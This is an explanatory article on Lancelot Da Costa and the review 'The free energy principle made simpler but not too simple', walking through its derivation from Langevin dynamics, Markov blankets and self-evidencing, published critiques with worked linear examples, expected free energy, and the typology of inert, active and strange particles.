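# Lancelot Da Costa and "The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple"

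## The review, its starting equations and its definition of a thing

The free energy principle is a proposal in theoretical neuroscience and statistical physics. According to the principle, the most likely behaviour of anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or a person, has the same mathematical form as inference about what lies outside it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL), first proposed it as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and then as a theory of the whole brain. Other researchers have since applied it to immunology, anthropology and artificial intelligence. Opinion on it is divided. Maxwell Ramstead, who has written on it with Friston, conceded in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that in some respects "it has yet to live up to the hype".

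*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2023), a 29-page review in the journal *Physics Reports*, derives the principle from standard results in statistical physics. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) first released it as a preprint. Lancelot Da Costa, the second of its seven authors and the corresponding author, came to the subject from pure mathematics. He studied at EPFL in Lausanne, in Toronto and at Cambridge before taking a research master's in brain sciences at UCL under Friston and Biswa Sengupta, according to the notes to an interview on the podcast MLST. His affiliations in the review were UCL's Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging and the mathematics department of Imperial College London. By December 2025 they had changed to the company VERSES in Los Angeles and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, according to *Active inference and artificial reasoning*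 (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025).

The review is also a chapter of Da Costa's 2024 doctoral thesis. He says he wrote parts of the draft and did parts of the mathematical analysis and proofs, so its results are joint work. He says he did all of the proofs for an earlier paper, *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (2021), written with Friston, Conor Heins and Grigorios Pavliotis.

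That paper was one of several steps towards the review. In 2013, in *Life as we know it*, Friston argued that a statistical boundary should form wherever the parts of a system act on one another only at short range. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, built a book-length "theory of every 'thing'" on such boundaries. In it, each thing consists of smaller things with their own boundaries, and quantum, statistical and classical mechanics are limiting cases. In a footnote, Friston called the work an exercise in self-teaching, over-long and reliant on fields in which he was no expert. The 2021 paper treated a narrower problem more strictly. It assumed that the boundary exists and that the system's statistics do not change with time, and examined when the inside of the system can count as inferring the outside. The review restates the whole argument from the beginning,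 with simpler assumptions and in a conversational style.

### A question turned round

Many theories in biology address the question of what things must do to exist. Friston and his co-authors reverse it, asking "if things exist, what must they do?" They first define a thing mathematically, then work out what motion the definition implies for anything that meets it.

An answer of this sort cannot fail in the way a prediction fails, because it follows from the definition. The review is open about that. It calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action, the rule in mechanics that picks out the path a body takes by means of a single quantity, the action, added up along the path. Hamilton's principle does not teach anyone to throw a ball. Give it the ball's mass and the forces on it, though, and it supplies everything needed to compute where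 the ball will go. (A footnote suggests that Noether's theorem, which ties the symmetries of a physical system to its conserved quantities, may be the better analogy, and credits the thought to Beren Millidge.)

Friston and colleagues allow two places where evidence could come in. First, the principle's postulates might not fit the class of real systems they are meant for. Second, anyone who wants to simulate a particular creature has to write down a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over the creature's sensations and their causes. That model is a specific theory and can be wrong. If someone built one to predict how people move their eyes over a photograph of a face, and the recorded eye movements looked nothing like the predictions, that would be a reason to reject the model but not the principle.

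This is a coherent position, and physicists treat least action in much the same way. But if a failed model does not count against the principle, a successful one cannot count for much in its favour, since a different model built on the same principle might have predicted the opposite. The case for the principle then has to rest on its usefulness and on whether real cells and people satisfy its definition of "thing".

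### Flow, noise and surprisal

The derivation starts from the Langevin equation, a standard description of anything that moves partly by rule and partly by chance:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describe a system at one moment, and $\dot{x}$ is their rate of change. The flow, $f(x)$, is the direction and speed at which the system would move from each state if nothing disturbed it. Random fluctuations, $\omega$, follow a bell curve centred on zero with covariance $2\Gamma$, so a larger $\Gamma$ means stronger fluctuations.

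The equation treats the noise as so fast that it has no memory, so knowing that one push was to the left doesn't help predict the next. This works well for a pollen grain hit by water molecules but much less well for an animal, because what looks like noise at an animal's scale is usually the output of some other organised process and has a pattern in time. Friston and colleagues accept that biological fluctuations are often smooth, and treat them separately with a method that holds over short stretches of time. Da Costa has called the reliance on memoryless noise perhaps the main limitation of his doctoral work.

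With noise in the equation, nobody can say exactly where the system will be, only how probable each state is. A second standard result, the Fokker–Planck equation, gives the change in those probabilities over time. The review mostly works with their negative logarithm, the surprisal:

$$\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

A state with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a state with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of about 4.6. The term does not refer to the feeling of surprise. The action of a whole trajectory is likewise the negative logarithm of its probability. In the simplified form that the review uses, the system follows the path of least action, which is the most probable path, when the fluctuations are zero throughout.

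For most systems the probabilities keep shifting. The review considers only systems that settle down, meaning that from any starting point they come to occupy the same characteristic set of states with the same frequencies. This settled distribution is the steady-state density. The review makes this restriction because it defines a thing by a pattern in the probabilities, and if they changed from moment to moment, the thing might exist only for an instant. Settling down is still a large assumption for biology, where everything grows, ages and dies. But the density only has to stay constant over the timescale of interest, which is plausible for a cell over some minutes and less so for an embryo over some weeks.

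Once a steady state exists, the flow splits into parts:

$$f(x) = Q\nabla\Im(x) - \Gamma\nabla\Im(x) - \Lambda$$

$\nabla\Im$ is the slope of the surprisal. The term with $\Gamma$ points straight down that slope, towards more probable states. The term with $Q$ (a matrix that changes sign when one swaps its rows and columns) points at right angles to the slope, so it circulates the system among states of equal probability. $\Lambda$ is a correction that is zero when $Q$ is the same everywhere.

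A bead on a spring illustrates the first part. The spring pulls the bead back with a flow of $-kx$, noise moves it randomly, and its position settles into a bell curve with variance $\Gamma/k$. The surprisal is then $kx^2/2\Gamma$ plus a constant. Its slope is $kx/\Gamma$, and multiplying by $-\Gamma$ gives back $-kx$, the pull of the spring. If the bead can move in a plane and the liquid around it is stirred in circles, the bead swirls, but the bell curve stays the same because the stirring only moves the bead between equally likely positions. But a film of the bead would now look different run backwards. Physicists call such a state a nonequilibrium steady state. Living things have many circulations of this kind, such as heartbeats and daily rhythms.

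In the bead example, "descending surprisal" is the pull of a spring described in terms of probabilities. It follows from the steady state alone and does not imply that the bead is trying to do anything. Nothing in the argument so far has an inside or an outside, or holds beliefs.

### The boundary

The review uses conditional independence to separate the inside of a thing from its outside. Two quantities are conditionally independent, given a third, if someone who already knows the third learns nothing about the first from the second. For example, a geneticist can learn a good deal about a child's genome from a grandmother's. But if the geneticist already has the genome of the parent in between, the grandmother's adds nothing, because everything she passed on to the child went through that parent.

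A set of states that plays the parent's role between two other sets is a Markov blanket. In terms of surprisal the test is short. Take one internal and one external state: they are conditionally independent, given all the rest, exactly when the slope of the surprisal along one does not depend on the value of the other,

$$\frac{\partial^2 \Im}{\partial \mu\,\partial \eta} = 0.$$

The review then sorts every state of the system into one of four sets, which together make up what it calls a particular partition. ("Particular" is a pun on "particle".) External states $\eta$ lie outside the thing and internal states $\mu$ inside it. Sensory states $s$ and active states $a$ form the blanket between them. The simplest version of the partition is a rule about which set may appear in which equation of motion:

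$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}$$

The four noise terms are independent of one another. Internal states $\mu$ are missing from the first two lines, and external states $\eta$ from the last two. The review illustrates the scheme with a single-celled organism:

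| States | May respond directly to | May not respond directly to | In the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory, active | internal | the surroundings |
| Sensory | external, sensory, active | internal | the cell surface or membrane |
| Active | sensory, active, internal | external | actin filaments of the cytoskeleton, under the membrane |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal | external | the cell's interior |

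When a nutrient outside the cell binds to its surface, for example, the surface alters the chemistry inside. That chemistry rearranges the actin filaments, which push on the membrane and move the cell, changing what the surface meets next. Influence runs in a loop, but it passes between inside and outside only through the blanket. Active states can act on the world directly or through the sensory surface, as muscles do when they move the skin over them.

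The cell also shows how much the scheme idealises. Real cells constantly make new receptors and pull old ones in from the membrane, so the interior does shape the sensory surface. A modeller can keep the rule by counting these processes among the active states, but those states must then include much more than actin filaments.

Friston and colleagues use four sets of states rather than three because, they argue, at least two kinds of blanket state are needed to allow one-way influences across the boundary while keeping the inside and the outside conditionally independent. They call the active and internal states together the autonomous states, and the autonomous and sensory states together the particle, which can be of any size.

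The rule about influences concerns equations of motion, whereas a Markov blanket concerns probabilities, so the review has to derive the blanket from the rule. This is easy for whole paths, because the probability of a joint path contains no term that mixes the internal and external paths. Once the blanket's history and the starting states are fixed, that probability splits into one factor for the internal path and another for the external path. For states at a single moment, the derivation needs extra conditions on the circulating part of the flow, and researchers disagree about whether sparse influences guarantee a blanket in that case. Friston and his co-authors use the path version as their criterion. Something exists, in the sense that it can be distinguished from everything else, if and only if the flow of its internal states does not depend on external states, and vice versa.

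This notion of existence is deliberately minimal. The equations do not determine which side of the Markov blanket is the thing. As the review points out, one can swap internal states with external ones and sensory states with active ones, and the same account then describes the world as tracking the organism. The equations also do not specify which variables to measure or where to draw the boundary.

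Critics have objected to this last point. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* (2026), a computational test of the blanket condition, sums up two of their objections. The first, the "Markov blanket trick", is that if a modeller may impose the partition after the fact, any dynamics can be described as inference, and the claim becomes hard to falsify. The second is that the literature conflates two kinds of blanket. Judea Pearl's original, from 1988, is a pattern of independence in a probability distribution, and Friston's adds constraints on what influences what. The review's equations do at least state influence and independence separately, and Da Costa and his co-authors have already granted that the mathematics is unfalsifiable. The first objection still holds for applications. Calling a cell a thing in this sense is an empirical claim only if the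 modeller picks the four sets beforehand and checks them against data.

Everything up to this point applies equally to candle flames and concierges, two of the review's examples. It separates them with one distinction, between generic and precise particles. Random fluctuations in a precise particle's own states are negligible, so it responds predictably to its surroundings. The review suggests that living things are precise particles because they are large enough for the noise to average out. The "curious particles" in a later section heading are also precise particles, followed over longer periods. The classification of things as inert, active or strange comes from the companion paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, though Friston had already written about inert and active particles in 2019.

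## The derivation of self-evidencing and its tests in solvable models

A particle, as defined so far, has a boundary but no beliefs. The review supplies the beliefs by definition. For any values of the sensory states, the steady-state density gives a probability distribution over the external states, and it also gives a most likely internal state. Friston and colleagues pair the two and let the internal state stand for the distribution, much as the height of mercury in a thermometer stands for a temperature:

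$$q_{\boldsymbol{\mu}}(\eta) = p(\eta \mid s)$$

The bold $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the most likely internal state, and $q$ is the "belief" about external states. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution that a physical state encodes.

Variational free energy comes from statistics. Statisticians use it when the posterior, the distribution over hidden causes given the data, is too expensive to compute exactly. It depends on a belief $q$ and on the states $\pi$ of the particle:

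$$F(\pi) = \Im(\pi) + D\left[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid \pi)\right]$$

$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the true posterior. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal. In ordinary variational inference a computer starts with a poor belief and adjusts it to shrink $D$. In the review there is nothing to shrink. $D$ is zero by stipulation, because $q$ is the posterior by definition, and free energy simply equals surprisal. The flow already descended surprisal, apart from its circulating part, so it now descends free energy:

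$$\dot{\mathbf{a}} = (Q_{aa} - \Gamma_a)\nabla_a F + \dots \qquad \dot{\boldsymbol{\mu}} = (Q_{\mu\mu} - \Gamma_\mu)\nabla_\mu F + \dots$$

Swapping one quantity for an equal one adds no physics. What it adds is a second way of splitting the quantity up:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[-\ln p(\pi \mid \eta)\right]}_{\text{inaccuracy}} + \underbrace{D\left[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta)\right]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

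Inaccuracy is high when the belief makes the particle's own states improbable. Complexity is the distance between the belief and the prior, which is the distribution over external states before anything is known about the particle. A particle that descends free energy therefore looks as if it is accounting for its sensations while keeping its belief as close to the prior as possible. Statisticians call the probability that a model gives to data the model evidence. If the steady-state density is the model, surprisal is the negative logarithm of the model evidence, and the particle behaves as if it is gathering evidence for a model that implies its own existence, which is called self-evidencing.

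### A particle with four variables

The steps are easier to judge in a case small enough to solve by hand. Take one variable of each kind, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, with flow $-Hx$, $\Gamma = 1$ for each variable, and

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 6 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

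Each variable decays towards zero while its neighbours pull on it. The flow has no circulating component, so the steady state is a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$.

Suppose $s = 3$. The most likely active state is then $\frac{4}{6} \times 3 = 2$, and the most likely internal state $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is $\frac{2}{6} \times 3 = 1$. The external state has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. These proportions hold for every $s$, so the belief about the external state always has mean $1.5\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the most likely internal state determines the belief. Free energy at this point is 6.049, the sum of 4.595 for inaccuracy and 1.454 for complexity. With $s$ held at 3, the downhill slopes of free energy are $3 - 2a + \mu$ along $a$ and $a - 2\mu$ along $\mu$, which equal the flows of those two variables.

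The result changes if one conditions on both blanket states instead of the sensory state alone. The most likely internal state is then $a/2$ and the external mean is $s/2$. The blanket states $(s, a) = (3, 2)$ and $(5, 2)$ both give a most likely internal state of 1, but their external means are 1.5 and 2.5. No function maps 1 to both means, so the internal state no longer encodes a belief about the external mean. The review can condition on $s$ alone because, under its definition of sparse coupling, the sensory states by themselves separate the external states from the rest of the particle.

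Friston wrote in 2019 that a map from internal to external states "is assured", because every blanket state has a unique most likely internal state and a unique most likely external state. The example meets that premise but has no map. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) replaced this claim with a condition, at least for Gaussian steady states. The map exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. In matrix terms, $\ker \Sigma_{\mu b} \subset \ker \Sigma_{\eta b}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance and $\mu$, $b$ and $\eta$ are the internal, blanket and external states. If the couplings are random and there are at least as many internal states as blanket states, this holds with probability one. The review similarly limits the straightforward use of the principle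 to particles with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones.

### Sparse influences without a blanket

All of this takes for granted that inside and outside are independent, given the blanket, at a single moment. A chain of three variables shows that the rule about influences does not guarantee it:

$$\dot{\eta} = -\eta + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot{s} = \eta - s + \omega_s, \qquad \dot{\mu} = s - \mu + \omega_\mu$$

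with $\Gamma = 1$ throughout. The outside drives the sensory state, which drives the inside, and nothing runs back. In the steady state the covariance of $\eta$ and $\mu$ is $1/4$, their covariances with $s$ are $1/2$ and $7/8$, and the variance of $s$ is $3/2$. Given $s$, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{7}{8}}{\frac{3}{2}} = -\frac{1}{24}.$$

The dependence is weak but real, with a correlation of about $-0.04$. It arises because the internal state lags behind $s$. If $\eta$ is high now, $s$ has probably been rising, so the internal state is probably still low.

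The review excludes the chain by defining sparse coupling more strictly. The influence of $\eta$ on $\mu$, written using the steady-state density, is a sum of three parts, here 0.3005, −0.2638 and −0.0367, which cancel. Friston and colleagues count a coupling as sparse only if every part is zero, and they call cancellations "edge cases" in a footnote. But cancellations are the usual case in a family of four-variable linear systems that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) studied in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. These systems all obey the rule about influences, yet with one coupling strength fixed, a blanket appeared only at a few isolated values of the other. In one case, where every permitted coupling is $-2/3$, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the blanket is known.

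The converse also fails, because a system can have a perfect blanket even when its internal and external variables act directly on each other. Da Costa and colleagues give a three-variable example in which these direct effects have strengths of 2 and −2.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to the critique, accepting some of its observations but arguing that none undermined the principle. They wrote that the principle applies only where the rule about influences and the blanket both hold, which early formulations had not made explicit. They then worked out a form of the flow that ensures both by ruling out circulation between the autonomous states and the rest. This form allows circulation between internal and active states, which they suggest may be common in animals with brains, for instance in the pacemaker circuits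 behind breathing.

Biehl and colleagues showed that if all circulation between different sets is banned, as in the 2013 version, the four sets must form a chain. The sensory states then influence the internal states only through the active states, so it is doubtful whether "sensory" is still the right word. The four-variable example above has this structure.

Researchers have not agreed on how much circulation the argument allows. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) concludes that the free energy step, as then stated, appears to need the full ban, far more than the blanket itself requires. *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022) reports that in the linear systems it examined, only circulation between external and blanket states had to vanish. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues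 found that most of the weakly coupled linear systems they examined violate the assumption unless their couplings are highly symmetric. They explain that intuition misleads here because in a network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, but this rule does not apply to an organism that acts on what it senses, since it forms a loop.

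### Histories in place of moments

Conditioning on the whole history of $s$ removes the problem with the chain, because the history already shows whether $s$ has been rising and the external state adds no further information. The same holds for any system that obeys the rule about influences. This independence is the path version of the blanket, which the review uses as its criterion for a thing. It requires neither a steady state nor any limit on circulation.

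In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), Da Costa accepts that boundaries are properly defined by a blanket over paths, and says this became clear after the 2021 paper appeared. He also describes a "sparse coupling conjecture" that in systems with enough variables and enough nonlinearity, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states. So far the conjecture has been partly demonstrated, and simulations support it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) also defines objects by blankets over paths, and notes that the dynamics it uses do not generally produce steady states with blanket structure.

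The path version is safe because it requires little. It nearly restates the rule about which variables appear in which equation, and it does not by itself yield the belief $q$, which came from probabilities at one moment.

A recent simulation tested the momentary kind of blanket in a system too complicated to solve. For *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots*, John Pearson of Los Alamos simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow, divide, compete and die. He compared the concentration in each spot's core with that in a ring just outside it, across 96,315 observations. The two shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised this to 0.130 nats, when a blanket should have lowered it. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the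 difference between the two sides, so once the flow is fixed, each side reveals more about the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary lowered the figure only to 0.061 nats.

A thick boundary did work: given a surrounding band about one spot radius wide, the core was almost independent of what lay beyond it. But discs of the same size, placed where there was no spot, passed the test with a thinner band, so the separation comes from diffusion and isn't specific to anything organism-like. Pearson also computed a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, closely tracking a simple measure of how far a spot's profile was from the average. This is a reason not to treat a well-behaved free energy as a sign of inference. However, his chemistry has no noise and he tested only single moments, so his results don't bear on the path version.

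### Whether the descent amounts to inference

Grant the blanket, and the gap $D$ still needs attention. Biehl and colleagues were criticising the 2013 version of the argument, in which the belief depends on the actual internal state and not on the most likely one. They took the four-variable system above with every strength halved. The posterior for $\eta$ then has mean $s/2$ and variance 1. As the "belief" they chose a bell curve with variance 1 and a fixed mean $m$, which never responds to anything. The gap is

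$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2.$$

The gap between the resulting free energy and surprisal does not depend on $a$ or $\mu$, so the active and internal states descend both quantities in exactly the same way. The gap can still be large. With $m = 0$ and $s = 10$ it is 12.5 nats, and it has no upper limit. In another system, which satisfied both the influence rule and the blanket condition, no belief could satisfy the equations for both the active and internal states, because the first required the belief's mean to change by $-53/5$ for each unit of internal state and the second required $29/239$.

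Friston and colleagues answered that the size of the gap is irrelevant, because if the gap is the same everywhere, the slopes are the same and so is the motion. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap, so they claimed only that the motion approximates approximate inference. This is right about the motion, but it doesn't justify the word "belief", since the fixed bell curve also gives the right motion.

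Their better answer is that the later theory uses the most likely internal state, to which the two counterexamples no longer apply. Inference then appears only on average, as a brain's response to a flash of light appears when an experimenter averages many noisy trials. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal, outside their technical critique. But they object that the most likely internal state is computed from the blanket, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the inside and not to the blanket. In the four-variable example, at $s = 3$ the actual internal state averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so a belief read from it would have a mean between roughly 0.3 and 2.7 about two thirds of the time. Over the whole steady state, $s$ accounts for 37.5% of the variance of the external state and $\mu$ for about 6%.

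A further difficulty is that the most likely state moves when $s$ changes. At $s = 3$ the most likely values are $a = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, and the flows there are $3 - 4 + 1 = 0$ and $2 - 2 = 0$, because the most likely state is at the minimum of the free energy, where the slope is zero. If $s$ rises to 6, the minimum shifts to $a = 4$ and $\mu = 2$, and the slope there is again zero. The review's equation describes the motion of the most likely state as a descent on free energy, but in this example the equation holds only while $s$ is constant.

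The exchange over Aguilera and colleagues' paper was partly about this point. According to *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a published comment, one of the paper's two main conclusions was that free energy slopes are uninformative about how a linear system behaves. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that earlier papers had been ambiguous about the flow of the most likely state, but thought the critics had misread the relation between surprisal and free energy. *Particular flows and attracting sets* proposes looking at the slope from arbitrary internal states, where it need not vanish. That seems the sounder reading, and the review contains a version of it. A fast flow carries the particle towards its most likely state while that state drifts, so the particle seems to be "trying to hit a moving target". Free energy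 describes the fast flow well enough but is much less informative about how the most likely state drifts.

The critics replied in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They described the theory they had criticised as one of several within the programme, and said their main contribution was to show the value of testing such claims in specific models.

### The filter argument

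Friston and his co-authors ask whether their talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing", since ordinary variational inference works by reducing the gap $D$, which plays no part in their equations. Their answer uses generalised coordinates of motion, which record each variable's velocity, acceleration and so on as separate variables alongside its position. Over a short interval these numbers fix the whole path, just as the position, speed and acceleration of a car fix where it will be in the next second. A point in the enlarged space is therefore a path, so the safe kind of blanket, over paths, becomes a blanket over points. The noise must be smooth for the derivatives to exist.

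In these coordinates the probability of a path has a simple bell-curve form, and one can find the most likely internal path by solving

$$\dot{\vec{\mu}} = \mathbf{D}\vec{\mu} - \nabla_{\vec{\mu}} F(\vec{\pi})$$

The first term is a prediction, in which $\mathbf{D}$ moves each entry along by one, so position changes according to velocity and velocity according to acceleration. The second is a correction that reduces free energy, which can now be written in terms of prediction errors. Engineers already use equations of this form in Bayesian filters, which alternate prediction and correction to estimate a changing hidden quantity from a stream of noisy measurements. A navigation system, for example, estimates a car's position this way. When the particle has no active states, the equation coincides with generalised filtering, a scheme that includes the extended Kalman filter as a special case.

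This improves on the bare definition by tying the belief to a known algorithm, which a modeller can run on a stated generative model and compare with data. But it doesn't fully answer the charge. The belief still equals the posterior by definition, and although the equation's solutions converge on the most likely internal path, a noisy particle doesn't follow the equation at each instant. The expansion is exact only for linear flows and is otherwise a good approximation for short times. The review extends the descent to active states only if the active and internal paths are independent of the external path given the sensory path. Precise particles, whose own noise is negligible, meet that condition.

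## Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

The filter argument compresses a short stretch of a particle's history into a single point. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) reformulates the whole principle in terms of histories, then sorts particles by how they act. Five of the paper's seven authors also wrote the review, and the other two are Dalton Sakthivadivel and Maxwell Ramstead. A draft appeared in 2022.

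### Doing without a steady state

If someone cuts the spring in the earlier example of the bead, the bead wanders without limit. The variance of its position grows in proportion to time, so there is no steady-state density, and an argument that starts from one can't begin. The probability of a path is better behaved. From a known starting point, the action of a path is

$$\mathcal{A} = \int_0^\tau \frac{(\dot{x}-f)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt$$

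apart from constants and a correction that the review often omits too. The difference $\dot{x}-f$ is the push that noise must have supplied at each moment, so a path that needs large pushes is improbable. Neither $f$ nor $\Gamma$ changes with time. A given path from a given start therefore has the same probability today as tomorrow, although the bead never settles.

*On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) calls the path version the simplest and most general form of the principle, and notes that the earliest formulations also used paths. In a commentary on the companion paper, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) credit it with describing emergent dynamics "rather than merely (quasi-)steady states".

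This is a gain for biology, because the argument no longer has to assume that living things settle into a steady state. But the boundary still has to last as long as the particle is being described, with the same variables on each side. The belief is also still a matter of definition, though it is now about external paths instead of external states.

### The kinds

The typology distinguishes particles by whether they have active states, whether their own states are noisy, and whether their actions directly affect their internal states.

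| Kind | Influences and noise | Quantity minimised | Authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | Variational free energy | Infers its surroundings, like a Bayesian filter |
| Active | Internal states influence the outside through active states | Variational free energy, along the most likely path | Infers and also acts |
| Dissipative | Noise in the particle's own states | Variational free energy, along the most likely path | Small things, the subject of statistical mechanics |
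| Conservative | Negligible noise in the particle's own states | Expected free energy of a course of action | Larger things that appear to plan |
| Ordinary | Active states may influence internal states directly | As for its noise level | Its actions affect its interior directly |
| Strange | Conservative, and active states do not influence internal states directly | Generalised free energy | Infers its own actions, with apparent agency |

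The categories in the six rows overlap. If a fish is a strange particle, it is also an active and a conservative one. "Conservative" means the same as the review's "precise".

### Expected free energy

The claim that conservative particles appear to plan depends on a short piece of probability theory. Let $\alpha$ be a course of action, meaning a path of the autonomous states, and let $s$ and $\eta$ be the sensory and external paths. All probabilities take the particle's starting state as known. For any system, noisy or not, the rules of probability give

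$$-\ln p(\alpha) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(s,\alpha)\right]}_{\text{expected cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\left[p(\eta\mid s,\alpha)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid\alpha)\right]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{H\left[s\mid\eta,\alpha\right]}_{\text{sensory noise}}$$

The averages are over what the particle might sense and what might happen outside if it takes the course $\alpha$. Expected cost is the average improbability of the particle's whole path. Expected information gain is how far, on average, the sensations would shift a belief about the outside. The last term is the uncertainty about sensations that remains once the external path and the course of action are known. This term is zero when the sensory states have no noise. For continuous paths, this requires a measure of entropy that cannot be negative, which is the measure used in the review. Without this term,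 the improbability of a course of action equals expected cost minus expected information gain, which is the expected free energy $G$.

A small example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose events outside an animal's burrow can unfold in eight equally likely ways. In two of them, the animal stays in the burrow and senses only darkness. In the other six, it explores and encounters one of three scenes, each of which occurs in two of the six.

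| Course | Probability | Expected cost | Expected information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1/4 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Explore | 3/4 | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.288 |

The two courses have the same expected cost, and exploring is three times as likely, which fits its higher information gain. The equation does not show that the prospect of information made the animal explore, because the example starts with the probabilities and calculates the information gain from them. An observer could still call the animal curious. "Cost" measures how unusual a path is for that particle, not how harmful it is, so a moth that regularly flies into lamps incurs little cost by doing it again.

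The equality above holds for each course of action separately. The review reaches this result less directly, by showing that the two sides agree on average over all courses and concluding that they agree for each one. That inference requires $e^{-G}$ to be a normalised probability distribution.

In the review, Friston and colleagues also split expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the external events expected under a course of action and those typical for the particle. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about sensations that would remain if the external path were known. They use ambiguity to explain why creatures avoid dark rooms, where sensations reveal little about what is outside. But a particle without noise has only one possible path once the starting state and the external path are known. Its ambiguity is therefore always zero, so the companion paper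 calls the term "redundant" for such particles. In the example, the dark burrow has no more ambiguity than the open field, and $G$ equals the risk.

Ambiguity does matter in the simulations, where the modeller writes a generative model in which one external state can produce several different sensations. The review says that this model can differ greatly from the process that actually produces them. Such an agent avoids ambiguity because of how the modeller set up its model, not because of the derivation from noiseless motion. The cost also comes from the modeller's setup rather than that derivation. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues trace the form of expected free energy to the path formulation, but the cost in their equations scores outcomes against a stated set of preferences.

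Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley had raised a different objection in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). They argued that expected free energy is not just variational free energy extended to the future, and that the natural extension would discourage exploration. Variational free energy penalizes a belief's distance from its prior, which is called complexity, whereas expected free energy rewards an expected shift in belief. The review grants that the two are "fundamentally different kinds of functionals" and that expected free energy isn't a bound on anything.

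The path derivation is a good reply for conservative particles, because it obtains expected free energy from the probability of the action without extending variational free energy. It is a weaker defence of using the same formula to build agents with noisy senses, because the sensory noise term does not vanish for them.

### How a strange particle comes to act

In an ordinary particle, the equation for the internal states may contain the active states. A strange particle lacks that one influence:

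$$\dot{\mu} = f_\mu(s,\mu) \quad\text{in place of}\quad \dot{\mu} = f_\mu(s,a,\mu)$$

Internal states still drive active ones. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) give the same definition in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* and cite the published article.

The rest follows in a few steps. Since the particle's actions reach its interior only by changing what it senses, they stand in the same position as events outside. The sensory path separates the internal path from both, and the belief that the internal path encodes covers both:

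$$q_{\boldsymbol{\mu}}(\eta,a) = p(\eta,a\mid s)$$

Generalised free energy is variational free energy with the belief widened to include the particle's own course of action, which the particle now infers rather than registers. This belief needs a prior over courses of action, and expected free energy provides one. Courses with low expected cost and high information gain are therefore more likely before any sensation arrives.

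The internal states encode a belief about the particle's own action, for example that a fin is moving. This belief predicts certain sensations from the fin. If the fin is still, the sensations differ from the prediction and free energy is high. The active states then lower free energy by moving the fin, which makes the belief true.

The companion paper gives the example of a fish that an observer sees hunting for particles of food. On the strange-particle description, the fish believes that it is "propelled through water in a fortuitous and benevolent way" that brings the food to its mouth. It takes this to be how the world works and has no notion that it is swimming.

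So the "apparent autonomy or agency" in the paper's abstract is apparent to the observer, not to the fish. Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on “Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things”*, also refers to an "illusion of autonomy or agency", but reverses the direction of the missing influence, describing it as running from internal to active states. The direction matters because without any influence from internal to active states, the fish's beliefs could not move its fins.

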